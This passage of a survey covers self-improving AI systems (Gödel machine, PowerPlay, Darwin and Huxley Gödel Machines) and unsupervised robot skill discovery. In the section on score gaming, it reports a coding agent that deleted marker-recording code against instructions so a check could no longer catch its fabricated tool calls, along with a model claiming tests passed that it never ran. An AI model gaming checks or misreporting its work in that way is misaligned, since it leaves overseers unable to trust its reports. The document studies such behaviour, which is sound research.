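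Even with perfect axioms and fast hardware, the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved, and some useful rewrites may depend on such statements. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about improvements that nobody can prove. But human engineers rarely wait for a proof before they try a change and measure what happens.

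Finding a proof can also take far too long. The initial searcher tests programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. Suppose the right program has 12 instructions, each from a set of ten, and would take one second to produce the proof. It gets 10⁻¹² of the time, so the search would take about 10¹² seconds, or roughly 30,000 years. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one had managed a feasible implementation before powerful language-model agents arrived.

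### Improvement as a means to reward

The utility function does not mention improvement. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only to gain more of the reward its user chose, so its self-improvement is instrumental. Schmidhuber's own examples show how much the amount of improvement depends on the circumstances:

- A machine with a hard problem and a life of 100 years might spend ten of them building faster hardware.
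- A machine with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30, should make a small rewrite that gets it to the shop and leave the details of the route for later.
- A machine that earns the most by repeating one simple action as fast as possible may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

The last machine makes itself less capable because its capability has become a burden, much as a sea squirt digests part of its brain. A machine whose objective rewarded improvement for its own sake would have a reason to keep its proof searcher.

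Because its utility function accounts for the resources that computation uses, a Gödel machine stops improving itself at the same point as a purely instrumental agent. Schmidhuber also describes a variant that accepts a rewrite if it is at least as good as continuing to search. This variant could acquire a capability that adds nothing to its expected reward, as long as the capability uses no extra resources.

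A Gödel machine may change its utility function, but only if it proves that the change is better according to the old one. In principle, this requirement removes Salib's reason for an AI to avoid improving itself, because the proof must cover the consequences of the new goals.

### How PowerPlay chooses a task and learns it

PowerPlay drops the user's goal. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, starts with a solver that may be able to do almost nothing, and repeats these steps:

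1. The search picks a candidate program, trying short and fast ones first.
2. The candidate invents a task, which consists of an input, a test of success, and limits on time and storage.
3. The candidate makes a modified copy of the current solver.
4. The candidate tries to show that the modified solver can do the new task and all earlier ones, and that the current solver cannot do the new task.
5. If it succeeds, the modified solver replaces the current one and the task joins the list. If it fails, the search moves on to another candidate.

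An old task with a tighter limit counts as new, so the arm can add to its list by reaching a familiar point in half the time. The designer can set a minimum gain to prevent an endless series of tiny improvements.

In one version of PowerPlay, the search starts with a small time budget and doubles it until some candidate program succeeds. A candidate that is L bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ᴸ of the budget. If it needs t steps to invent the task, change the solver and check the result, it succeeds once the budget reaches about t × 2ᴸ.

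In this example, an arm could learn to reach a point, push a cube or stack two cubes. Suppose each candidate needs one step to produce a task and a modified solver, plus one step for each task it has to check. The program lengths are invented.

| Round | Budget for reaching | Budget for pushing | Budget for stacking | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 2³ = 16 | 2 × 2⁶ = 128 | 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 | Reaching |
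| 2 | Already solved | 3 × 2⁴ = 48 | 3 × 2⁸ = 768 | Pushing |
| 3 | Already solved | Already solved | 4 × 2⁵ = 128 | Stacking |

Pushing needs a smaller budget in round 2 because the new code can reuse the code for reaching. An even shorter change might make the arm push by overwriting its code for reaching, but PowerPlay would reject it because the arm could no longer reach. By round 3, stacking needs a budget of 128 instead of the 2,048 it would take to learn from scratch. The three accepted budgets add up to 192, less than a tenth of 2,048.

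Checking every old skill takes longer as the list grows. Schmidhuber suggests recording which parts of the solver each task uses, so that each change requires retesting only the tasks it could affect.

PowerPlay's rules also prevent a learner from gaining by forgetting a skill and relearning it, an exploit that absolute learning progress allows. PowerPlay rejects any change that loses the skill and never counts the same task twice. In this respect, it resembles a reward for the best competence so far.

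### Growth without a stopping point

PowerPlay's objective is to lengthen its list of solved tasks. Its loop has no final round, and its acceptance test does not compare a skill's value with the computation needed to find it. That computation determines which task comes next, but not whether the search continues. PowerPlay therefore has no stopping point of the kind a purely instrumental agent has.

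Growth can still slow down once the solver's storage is full, because the solver then has to make room by using the same code for several tasks. Schmidhuber expects it to become harder and harder to find new tasks without losing old skills, much as people learn fewer truly new behaviours after early childhood.

A softer version lets the solver lose some ability if its combined use of time and storage across all tasks goes down. This version also rewards each new task, and Schmidhuber sets the reward higher than the longest time allowed for solving the task, so the system still has an incentive to invent tasks.

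Schmidhuber warns against running general versions of PowerPlay, without controls, on networks where they could operate physical devices and acquire more computing power. Such systems would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict, he writes, "only driven by a desire to increase their general problem-solving capacity". He compares them to people who seek power once they have met their basic needs.

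However, the drive to improve belongs to the search and not necessarily to the solver, which only has to do the tasks on the list. Schmidhuber also suggests having the solver propose the next task and the next change to itself, in which case it would be working on its own improvement.

### What "simplest still unsolvable" favours

In PowerPlay, the simplest task is the one that takes the least computation to invent, learn and check. The solver's repertoire therefore grows in small steps from what it can already do. This measure also favours changes that affect few earlier skills, because they are quicker to check, so the solver tends to divide into fairly independent parts.

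But a task that needs only a small budget may be useless. If the arm could learn to reach its first point slightly faster with a budget of 32, PowerPlay would normally accept this before stacking, and might then find another small gain in speed. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the search can sacrifice large long-term gains in this way. He expects easy tasks to run out fairly soon, because the solver has limited capacity and each new skill also solves many tasks that nobody has tested.

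Random noise could prolong the supply of new tasks. In an unpredictable environment, the basic version of PowerPlay checks an old skill by replaying recorded inputs, and it treats the same goal with different noise as a different task. A robot arm in front of a fan might therefore add a "new" task for each gust it memorised. This exploit is only a prediction from the rules. Schmidhuber also describes a version that estimates performance from repeated trials, which should make the exploit less likely.

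The first experiments used neural networks, including one that keeps track of which connections it uses. In Schmidhuber's summary, the networks kept adding solutions to problems they had invented, and sometimes made old solutions faster or more compact. One network divided itself into modules and often reused earlier code. These results show that the procedure can build a growing repertoire, but not that the repertoire is useful. Schmidhuber calls for research on when invented tasks help with tasks set from outside, and notes that invented tasks could even slow the search for a solution.

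### Replacing proof with a coding test

Engineers can avoid the work of proving that a rewrite helps by testing it instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did this in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) with a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent could rewrite its own tools and working methods, but the language model stayed the same.

The system starts with an archive of one agent. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, and a separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

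An agent that solves a fraction α of its test problems and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves half the problems and has four children has a weight of 0.1. One that solves 20% and has no children has a weight of about 0.047, so it is about half as likely to be chosen. Giving weaker agents a chance helped in practice, because two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

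Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench contains reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. They compared it with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
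| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The most informative version is the one in which the original agent makes all the changes, because its agents get better at coding but the agent that edits them does not. It achieved about 60% of the full system's gain on each benchmark. So at most about 40% of the gain came from agents becoming better at improving agents, and some of that may be due to chance. The Polyglot subset had only 50 problems, so the best of many agents may have scored well partly by luck. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7% of problems, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

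Some of the improvements carried over to other models and tasks. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot problems, although it had not been developed on that benchmark. With other models, the agent developed on Polyglot beat the starting agent by little more than one percentage point.

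A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Two of the simpler versions, the one with a fixed editor and the one without an archive, cost about $10,000 each, so the full system had a larger budget as well as a better method.

### How one agent gamed its score

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to stop agents from falsely reporting tool use. The language model sometimes wrote that a test had passed when it had not run one. To detect this, the researchers had the software insert special markers whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

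One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone, so the check could no longer detect the problem. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating, partly by deleting invented tool calls from its text. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents during self-modification, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

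In the main coding experiments, the model that suggested improvements could see the hidden tests for the failed problem. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised the answers.

A Gödel machine would make the rewrite that removed the markers if its utility function described only the score, but it would have no reason to if the function described the real goal. Requiring a proof protects the machine against mistakes about what a rewrite will achieve, but not against a badly chosen utility function.

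### Choosing agents by their descendants

A good coder may not be good at producing better coders. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang, Piekos and colleagues published in 2025, therefore judges an agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe how it chooses parents. For each agent, it adds up the successes and failures of the whole clade and draws a random number from

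Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures))

The agent with the highest number becomes the parent. The numbers centre on the clade's success rate, and a larger κ reduces their spread.

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 problems and its descendants solve 4 of 20, while agent B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 14 of 20. If both have the same number of working children, the Darwin Gödel Machine favors A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine usually picks B, because its draws average 0.59 for B and 0.34 for A.

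According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of their clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. The working system only estimates that value from a limited number of tests.

This rule comes closer to rewarding the ability to improve than the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule does. It can favour an agent that performs worse now if its descendants perform better, much as the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments favoured agents that gave up immediate reward. But the measure of success is still the number of coding problems solved.

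The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps this selection rule but changes how agents diagnose their faults. Its predecessors edit an agent after looking at one failure. The new system can also compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If a failed task depends on five parts of the code and one is faulty, a random guess finds the fault one time in five, but if a second failure has the same cause and shares only two of those parts, a guess between those two is right half the time.

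Liu and colleagues report that the system raised the Polyglot score of an agent based on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 50.8% to 93.3%. The starting score was already well above the best score of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used an older model, so the difference in final scores does not measure how much better the new method is. Liu and colleagues also report consistent gains over earlier methods on both Polyglot and SWE-bench.

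### Improvement for a benchmark

These successors to the Gödel machine are modified to score higher on a benchmark. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that solves more coding problems gets more descendants, and it receives each proposed change to its own code as a written task. It can carry out the task without any tendency to improve itself, just as it would fix a bug in someone else's program.

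The benchmark also provides a stopping point. The Darwin Gödel Machine never chooses a parent with a perfect score, and the Mendel Gödel Machine cannot modify an agent without a failure to learn from. But below a perfect score, neither selection rule weighs a gain in performance against the cost of running the agent. Zhang and colleagues found that their better agents cost more to run, so such a system could build up surplus capability before it stops.

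The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure for modifying agents. This brings them closer to the original Gödel machine, but a system that can edit its own method of improvement may still use that method only to raise a score.

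Changing the tasks could make a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems could evolve the tasks along with the agents, so that improvement no longer depends on a single objective. With a steady supply of new tasks, such a system might never reach a perfect score, and like PowerPlay it would have no built-in stopping point.

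## Skills learned before any task is given, and how many of them later tasks use

PowerPlay tests every new skill on a task it has invented, whereas *skill discovery* uses no tasks during training. A robot learns a set of behaviours that an observer could tell apart, and researchers hope that some will be useful for tasks it is given later. If those tasks use only a few of the behaviours, the rest look like surplus capability. A skill beyond the robot's tasks may be one that no task ever uses, one that helps with a task nobody foresaw, or one that makes the robot dangerous, and each of these needs a different measurement.

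### How DIAYN rewards a skill

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced a method called DIAYN, which repeats these steps:

1. The software draws a label at random, such as a number from 1 to 50.
2. The policy receives the label along with the state, and acts on it for a whole episode.
3. A second network, the classifier, looks at each state the robot reaches and guesses the label.
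4. The policy earns more reward the more probability the classifier gives to the true label.
5. The classifier trains on the same states, so that it guesses better next time.

A *skill* is what the policy does when given one particular label. The reward at each step is

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where z is the label, s is the state, q(z | s) is the probability the classifier gives to that label, and p(z) is the probability with which the software draws it.

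Suppose a robot arm has four equally likely skills, so p(z) is 0.25. If the classifier assigns probability 0.9 to the correct skill, the reward is log 0.9 − log 0.25, or about 1.28. If it assigns 0.25 to each skill, the reward is zero. The maximum reward per step is log 4, or about 1.39.

The reward therefore measures how distinguishable the skills are, not how hard or useful they are. Four skills that hold the fingertip still at four points a few centimetres apart can earn the maximum, and four ways of stacking cubes could earn no more. Eysenbach and colleagues recognise that slight differences in states can make skills distinguishable without making them diverse in any interesting sense, so they also reward each skill for acting as randomly as possible. A skill that acts randomly stays recognisable only if its states are far from those of the other skills, so this pushes the skills apart.

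DIAYN rewards an agent most when a classifier can tell which of its skills is in use. Benchmark papers call the method "competence-based", although it does not reward the agent for reaching a goal or for getting better at one. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* separates four things that psychologists have meant by competence: having an effect, using a skill, performing a task well, and growing in ability. It matches DIAYN to using a skill, because the reward depends on telling skills apart. The reward also has a ceiling, because the designer fixes the number of skill labels in advance and a better version of a skill earns nothing extra once the classifier is always right. DIAYN can therefore produce skills without a task, but it gives the agent no lasting incentive to improve.

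### What the skills could do

Eysenbach and colleagues scored the finished skills on standard tasks not used in training. For the hopper, a simulated robot, the usual task is to hop forwards. Some of its skills kept it hopping or standing for the whole episode and scored at least 1,000, while ordinary algorithms trained on the task reach 1,000 to 3,000. Other skills made it lunge forwards or dive backwards and scored between 100 and 1,000, and others made it fall over immediately and scored less than 100. A simulated four-legged robot called the ant learned to move in many directions, but mostly in arcs. An ant that does nothing scores roughly 1,000 on running forwards, and none of the learned skills scored above 1,000.

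Eysenbach and colleagues picked the skill that scored highest on a task and trained it further with the task's own reward. Three robots learned their tasks faster this way than from scratch. The comparison leaves out the time spent learning the skills, on the assumption that practice without a task reward uses no scarce resources or that the time will be spread over many tasks.

### The 2021 benchmark

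Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, set up a common test for such methods, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Each robot first practises for up to 2 million steps with an intrinsic reward, which is called *pretraining*. It then gets 100,000 steps with the reward for an assigned task, called *fine-tuning*. There are three simulated robots with four tasks each:

- a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk, run and flip
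- a four-legged robot that has to stand, walk, run and jump
- a robot arm that has to reach four different positions

The benchmark compares eight methods from three families. They use the same learning algorithm and differ only in the intrinsic reward.

| Family | Rewards the robot for | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-based | Situations it predicts badly or is unsure about | ICM, Disagreement, RND |
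| Data-based | Reaching varied states | APT, ProtoRL |
| Competence-based | Skills that a classifier can recognise, sometimes along with varied states | SMM, DIAYN, APS |

Laskin and colleagues would count the benchmark as solved if a pretrained robot, after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, matched what an ordinary learner achieves in 2 million steps on the same task. No method came close on most tasks, and the best reached 40–70% of that level. When the robots received exact positions and speeds rather than camera images, a robot with no pretraining did about as well as most of the pretrained ones.

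The competence-based family did worst overall. Laskin and colleagues write that none of its methods had the best average on any task, but this can't be true for every length of pretraining, because APS, one of those methods, beat every other method on all four tasks for the four-legged robot after only 100,000 steps of pretraining from positions and speeds. It scored 664 on walking, and the next best method scored 265.

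Longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the results worse in 9 of 18 comparisons. With APS on the robot arm, the average score over the four reaching tasks rose from about 100 without pretraining to 165 after 100,000 steps of pretraining, then fell sharply to 84 after 2 million.

Laskin and colleagues suspect that the competence-based methods allowed too few skills. In their tests, DIAYN had 16 skill labels. A robot that keeps going after it falls can do many more things than that, and DIAYN may use all 16 labels on different ways of lying on the ground because those are the easiest to tell apart.

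Earlier tests had hidden this problem. In the simulator that Eysenbach and colleagues used, an episode of the hopper ends when it falls over. DIAYN's reward is rarely negative, so the hopper usually earns more by staying upright. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *CIC*, tested how much this matters by giving a hopper a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it did. This constant reward led to higher task scores than DIAYN in that simulator, but both scored close to zero in one where every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Much of what looked like learning a useful skill was therefore due to a human-written rule about when to end the episode.

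### CIC and METRA

Contrastive Intrinsic Control (CIC) represents each skill as a list of 64 numbers instead of one of a few labels, which allows many more skills. It also changes the reward, by learning a map on which similar movements lie close together and rewarding the robot for movements that are far from their nearest neighbours. On the benchmark, CIC scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier competence-based method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the best earlier method of any kind.

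This success is weak evidence for rewarding recognisable skills. When Laskin and colleagues tried four versions of CIC's reward on the walker and the four-legged robot, the version that rewarded only variety averaged 0.78, while one that also rewarded recognisable skills averaged 0.62. But the method collapsed when it built the map without matching skills to movements.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, tried to keep robots from settling for easy skills. Their method gives more reward for changes that are hard to bring about with the robot's current skills, and less as those changes become easy. This makes it the closest of these methods to rewarding growth. It found skills for moving objects as well as for walking.

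METRA, which Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) introduced in *METRA*, rewards distance instead. A recognisability reward treats two skills as equally good whether they end a centimetre apart or across the room from each other. METRA learns a map φ that turns each state into a point, and each skill z is a direction on the map. When the robot moves from state s to state s′, it earns

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

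subject to the rule that consecutive states lie at most 1 apart on the map. Two points 30 apart are therefore at least 30 steps apart in the world, and the robot can earn a lot only by going somewhere that takes a long time to reach.

Suppose an episode takes the arm from (0, 0) to (3, 4) on the map. Its total reward is 5 if its skill was the direction (0.6, 0.8), and 3 if its skill was (1, 0). The positions in between cancel out, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the arm gains nothing by moving back and forth.

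Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first unsupervised reinforcement learning method to discover varied ways of moving for a four-legged robot and a humanoid using only camera images. However, its reward doesn't measure how useful a skill is. A robot arm would earn very little for tightening its grip, because that takes only a few steps, even though it can't carry a cup without doing so.

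### Where results stand in 2026

The benchmark's low scores are out of date. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reports near-optimal results from camera images, where the 2021 methods had struggled most. It also notes a weakness in the benchmark, which tests robots in almost the same environment where they practise. Having learned how that environment works gives a robot an advantage it would lose elsewhere, although pretraining still helped when the researchers altered the robot's surroundings.

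More recent studies use settings too different to give a common ranking. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) still describes rewards for distinguishable behaviour as typical, while *COLLIE* (2026) singles out methods that maximise distance. *COLLIE* also describes a shift towards using prior knowledge or human feedback to steer robots away from "unnecessary exploration". This approach partly gives up the original idea of learning skills without any view of what they are for.

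### Skills that no later task uses

The obvious measurement is the share of skills that at least one later task selects. The benchmark's procedure limits this share, because the software spends the first 4,000 steps of fine-tuning looking for the skill that best suits the task, then trains the robot with that skill alone. A robot with 16 skills and four tasks can therefore use at most a quarter of its skills, however good the other twelve are. CIC's skills form a continuous range, so they can't be counted. Laskin and colleagues say that most of them are rather chaotic, and that one can pick out individual skills for balancing, walking or flipping.

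A low share of skills used by later tasks can mean that the other skills are useless or that there are few tasks. It also doesn't measure how unselected skills contribute during training, when all the skills use the same network and each pushes the others to reach different states. A fairer test is to train again with fewer skills and see whether the robot does worse.

Eysenbach and colleagues ran two experiments in which skills not needed for a single task were useful across many. In the first, a point had to reach 25 goals spread evenly over a square, and a controller chose which skill to use. One skill was enough for any one goal, but the average score rose with the number of skills available. In the second, the software had to find the skill that best matched a demonstration. Across 600 demonstrations, a robot with 50 skills matched them more closely than a robot with five. However, the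 demonstrations came from another run of DIAYN, so they were the kind of behaviour that DIAYN tends to produce.

Skills can also be extracted from recordings of behaviour. Each skill found this way has already occurred in someone's behaviour, which DIAYN does not guarantee. In *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery*, Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) split unlabelled recordings of play in Minecraft and a similar game into skills, arranged these into a hierarchy, and included reuse among their measures of quality. Their method beat earlier ones, and a first trial suggested that the hierarchies speed up learning on later tasks.

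### Skills that help with unforeseen tasks

The best measure here is *zero-shot* performance, which is how well a robot does on a new task without further training. The hopper skills that scored over 1,000 passed such a test, though the rule about falling helped. Park and colleagues say that METRA outperformed earlier methods and that its skills can solve various later tasks zero-shot. In the CIC experiments, zero-shot performance was poor when each skill was described by fewer than ten numbers and best when it was described by 64, which suggests that a larger repertoire is more likely to contain a skill that suits the task.

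The people who chose the robots and simulators knew that the tests would involve walking, running and reaching, so none of these tasks was truly unforeseen. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried giving the classifier only the position of the ant's centre of mass, so that the skills had to differ in where the ant went. The ant then did better at walking to a series of points. This change helped because the researchers knew that the task would involve moving to different places. A stricter test would have one group train the robot and another choose the tasks afterwards.

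### Skills that are hazards

DIAYN rewards a robot for learning recognisably different behaviours, even if they are all ways of falling. Falling does no damage in a simulator, but it may break a real robot. Laskin and colleagues warned in their benchmark paper that robots trained without a task could harm themselves or their surroundings, and called for ways to keep exploration within human preferences.

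To measure the hazard, one could count how many skills lead to unsafe states, with and without a safeguard, and check how many useful skills the safeguard removes. One kind of safeguard is a hard limit. The robot system in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) learns on real hardware, and its designers treat falling as a skill to avoid. For every skill z and state s, the system estimates

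C(s, z) = the expected sum of future safety costs, with later costs discounted

and looks for the best version of the skill that keeps C at or below zero. The robot can still learn many gaits, but it has to give up those that it expects to end in a fall.

The other kind uses human judgement. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) collects people's preferences between behaviours and adds them to the reward with a weight α. In one test, a robot moves around a room with hazardous areas it should avoid. In most of the test environments, the method found skills that agreed with people's preferences, whatever the random starting point. When the researchers made α negative, the method found skills contrary to human values, and they advise others to keep it positive. Anyone who controls the training can therefore reverse the safeguard by changing the sign of α.

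A dangerous skill that no task needs is still dangerous, because it remains in the network and will run whenever something supplies its label. In one experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues, a controller learned to navigate by choosing skills for a simulated ant and running each for 100 steps. Such a controller has to try skills to learn what they do, so it may well try the harmful ones.

### Waste or insurance

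One argument for calling unused skills a waste is that practicing them takes steps that could go to the tasks themselves. In the benchmark, four tasks share 2 million steps of pretraining and then take 100,000 steps each, which comes to 600,000 steps per task. The robot without pretraining gets only 100,000. It still sometimes did as well as the pretrained robots, and it would presumably do better with 600,000. If a step of practice counts as much as a step of work on the task, pretraining looks like a poor use of steps in many of the 2021 results.

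Defenders can reply that practice often takes less human effort than training on a task, because a simulator runs unattended, whereas a task reward may require a person to judge every attempt. The 2 million practice steps also happen only once, so with 40 tasks instead of four, they would add only 50,000 steps to each.

A low rate of use doesn't show that skills weren't worth learning. Suppose a robot learns 50 skills, each of which takes one unit of effort to learn and has a 2% chance of ever being needed. On average, the robot will use one of them. If having the right skill ready saves 200 units, the expected saving is four times the effort of learning all 50. If it saves only 20, the robot loses 30 units on average. These numbers are invented, but the expected share of unused skills is 98% in both cases, so that share alone can't determine whether the skills were worth learning. The calculation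 should also include any harm the skills might cause. When a skill saves 200 units if needed, its expected benefit is 4 units and learning it takes 1, so an expected harm equivalent to more than 3 units would make it not worth having.

The faster a robot can learn a skill when the need arises, the weaker the case for learning it in advance, except for skills the robot needs at once, such as getting up after a fall. CIC's four-legged robot learned to flip itself upright during pretraining because nothing stopped it from ending up on its back. A limit strict enough to prevent falls would protect the robot's hardware, but it would also keep the robot from practicing how to recover.

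## The range of available goals as a limit on growth

A robot that learns skills in advance will run out of skills to learn if its goal space is small enough. Signed learning progress on each goal adds up to at most 1, so with N goals

total signed LP ≤ N

Impossible goals add nothing, so the total cannot exceed the number of achievable goals either. This limit assumes that the software measures every loss, and it does not apply to absolute LP or competence rewards.

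### A stopping point above the instrumental one

In the earlier model of the stopping point, an agent with a final reward of 1 or more per unit of capability never stopped improving, because the reward never ran out. Suppose instead that the agent is rewarded for signed LP on ten goals of its own, and that at capability c its total comes to

10(1 − e^(−c/5))

This total approaches 10 but never exceeds it. The agent stops when one more unit of capability brings in exactly what it costs:

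10e^(−c) + 2e^(−c/5) = 1

The solution is c ≈ 4.24. A purely instrumental agent stops at 2.30, so the surplus is 1.94. The final reward for each additional unit of c falls from 2 at c = 0 to 0.86 at the stopping point. There, the agent's average competence on its own ten goals is only about 57%, because raising it further would reduce the agent's net benefit.

With 100 such goals the agent would stop at about 15, and with 1,000 it would stop at about 26.5. In this invented example, a larger goal space produces more surplus capability, but the agent always stops eventually if the space is finite.

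### What sets the limit

At least five things can limit what an agent has left to learn:

- **The list of goals.** If the robot arm's software holds twenty targets, the arm never practises a twenty-first.
- **The representation.** Three coordinates can describe a fingertip position but not a stack of cups.
- **The achievement test.** If the test accepts anything within a centimetre, accuracy to a millimetre earns nothing extra.
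- **The environment.** The arm cannot learn to pour if nothing on the table holds liquid.
- **The learner's capacity.** A network may be too small for another skill, or may lose an old one while learning it.

Removing one limit on growth helps only if other limits don't already prevent it. CURIOUS, for example, has a fixed list of modules, such as reaching and stacking. Each module contains infinitely many target positions, but the software measures competence only once per module. With four modules, total signed learning progress is therefore at most 4. Once the arm succeeds every time, the software measures no further progress, even if the arm's movements are still becoming faster or more precise.

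### Goals drawn from images

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, did without a list. Their method, RIG, lets a robot arm with only a camera set its own goals:

1. The arm moves at random while the camera records images.
2. A network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a few numbers and to rebuild the image from them.
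3. The software draws a new set of numbers at random from a distribution fitted to the recorded ones. This is the goal.
4. The policy tries to make the scene match the goal.
5. From time to time, the network trains again on a mixture of old images and images from practice.

The reward at each step is

r = −‖z − z_g‖

where z is the compressed current image and z_g the compressed goal. The closer the two are, the higher the reward. A physical arm learned to reach in about an hour. When it had to push a puck, the puck ended up 4.5 cm from its target on average, compared with 14.9 cm for an earlier method.

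RIG's goal space is continuous, so it contains infinitely many goals. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* contrasts this with DIAYN's fixed number of skills and points out that an agent can reuse what it learned on one goal for nearby goals. An arm that can push a puck to one spot can nearly always push it a millimetre further, so the new goal offers almost no learning progress.

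The network learns from images the arm has recorded, so its goals resemble outcomes that have already occurred, but some are still out of reach. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) notes that RIG assumes the arm can reach every recorded state at any time, which may be false. For example, the arm cannot reach a recorded state with a red puck if the current puck is blue. According to *Physically-Grounded Goal Imagination* (2025), RIG can also generate physically implausible goals. Such goals enlarge the goal space without adding anything the arm can learn.

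### Goals composed in language

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that makes up goals in words to get beyond outcomes already seen. It acts in a two-dimensional simulated world with animals, plants, furniture, food and water. It can go somewhere, grasp an object, or make an animal or plant grow by bringing it supplies. After each episode, a program acting as a caregiver describes what the agent achieved. The agent adopts these descriptions as goals and uses them to train a second network, which judges whether the agent has achieved a goal.

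IMAGINE composes further goals by swapping words. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ by one word, so IMAGINE treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then form "grow green tree", which the caregiver never mentions. This rule produced 136 new goals, including 56 of the 64 achievable goals that Colas and colleagues had held back for testing. The other 80 were ungrammatical or impossible, such as growing a lamp.

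With imagined goals, the agent succeeded at 76% of its attempts on the held-back goals, compared with 51% without them. Part of the gain came from practice at growing plants. At first the agent brought plants food as often as water, because animals grow with either. Its learned test counted an attempt as a success only when it brought water, so it began to bring water more often. When Colas and colleagues replaced the imagined goals with random strings of words, the agent did not improve significantly on the held-back goals, so the gain did not come just from having more goals.

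The other limits remained. The world had 256 achievable goals, so signed LP could not have exceeded 256, however many sentences the agent composed. (IMAGINE chose goals at random and received no reward for progress.) The caregiver never used the word "flower", so the agent could not form the eight test goals about flowers. The benefit of imagination also depended on the policy network. With a network that took in the whole scene at once, instead of processing each object separately, success on the held-back goals was 15% with imagination and 17% without.

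The learned test could also be wrong. On a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, it scored 0.98 on goals the caregiver had described and 0.64 on goals held back. If such a test wrongly judged that a lamp had grown, an impossible goal would count as achievable, and an agent rewarded for learning progress could be rewarded for seeming to improve at it.

### Generated worlds

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, generated the surroundings as well as the goals. A task in their simulator, XLand, combines a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player and the policies of any other players. Goals consist of basic conditions, such as being near, seeing or holding something, joined by "and" and "or". For example, a player might have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or keep an opponent in sight. The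 player receives a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal is satisfied.

With m basic conditions, there are 2^(2^m) logically different combinations, which is 16 for two conditions and about 4.3 billion for five. But all these goals concern the same few relations between objects, players and floors. Each goal also depends only on the present state, so none can require a player to touch one object before another.

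Training on a fixed mixture of tasks did not work, so Stooke and colleagues changed the tasks in response to the agents' performance and had each generation of agents learn from the one before. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that were far from anything in its training. This is a much lower standard than mastery. Stooke and colleagues write that their process ensures "the agent never stops learning", but a finite run can only show that learning had not stopped by the end.

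*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) adds rules to XLand that change how a world works, such as one that makes certain pairs of objects disappear. Its Adaptive Agent has a large memory and learns to work out an unfamiliar world by trial and error, about as quickly as people do. The researchers drew a large pool of training tasks in advance, so the number of available tasks, N, was fixed for any given run, although they call the task space open-ended.

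### Predicting progress across a large goal space

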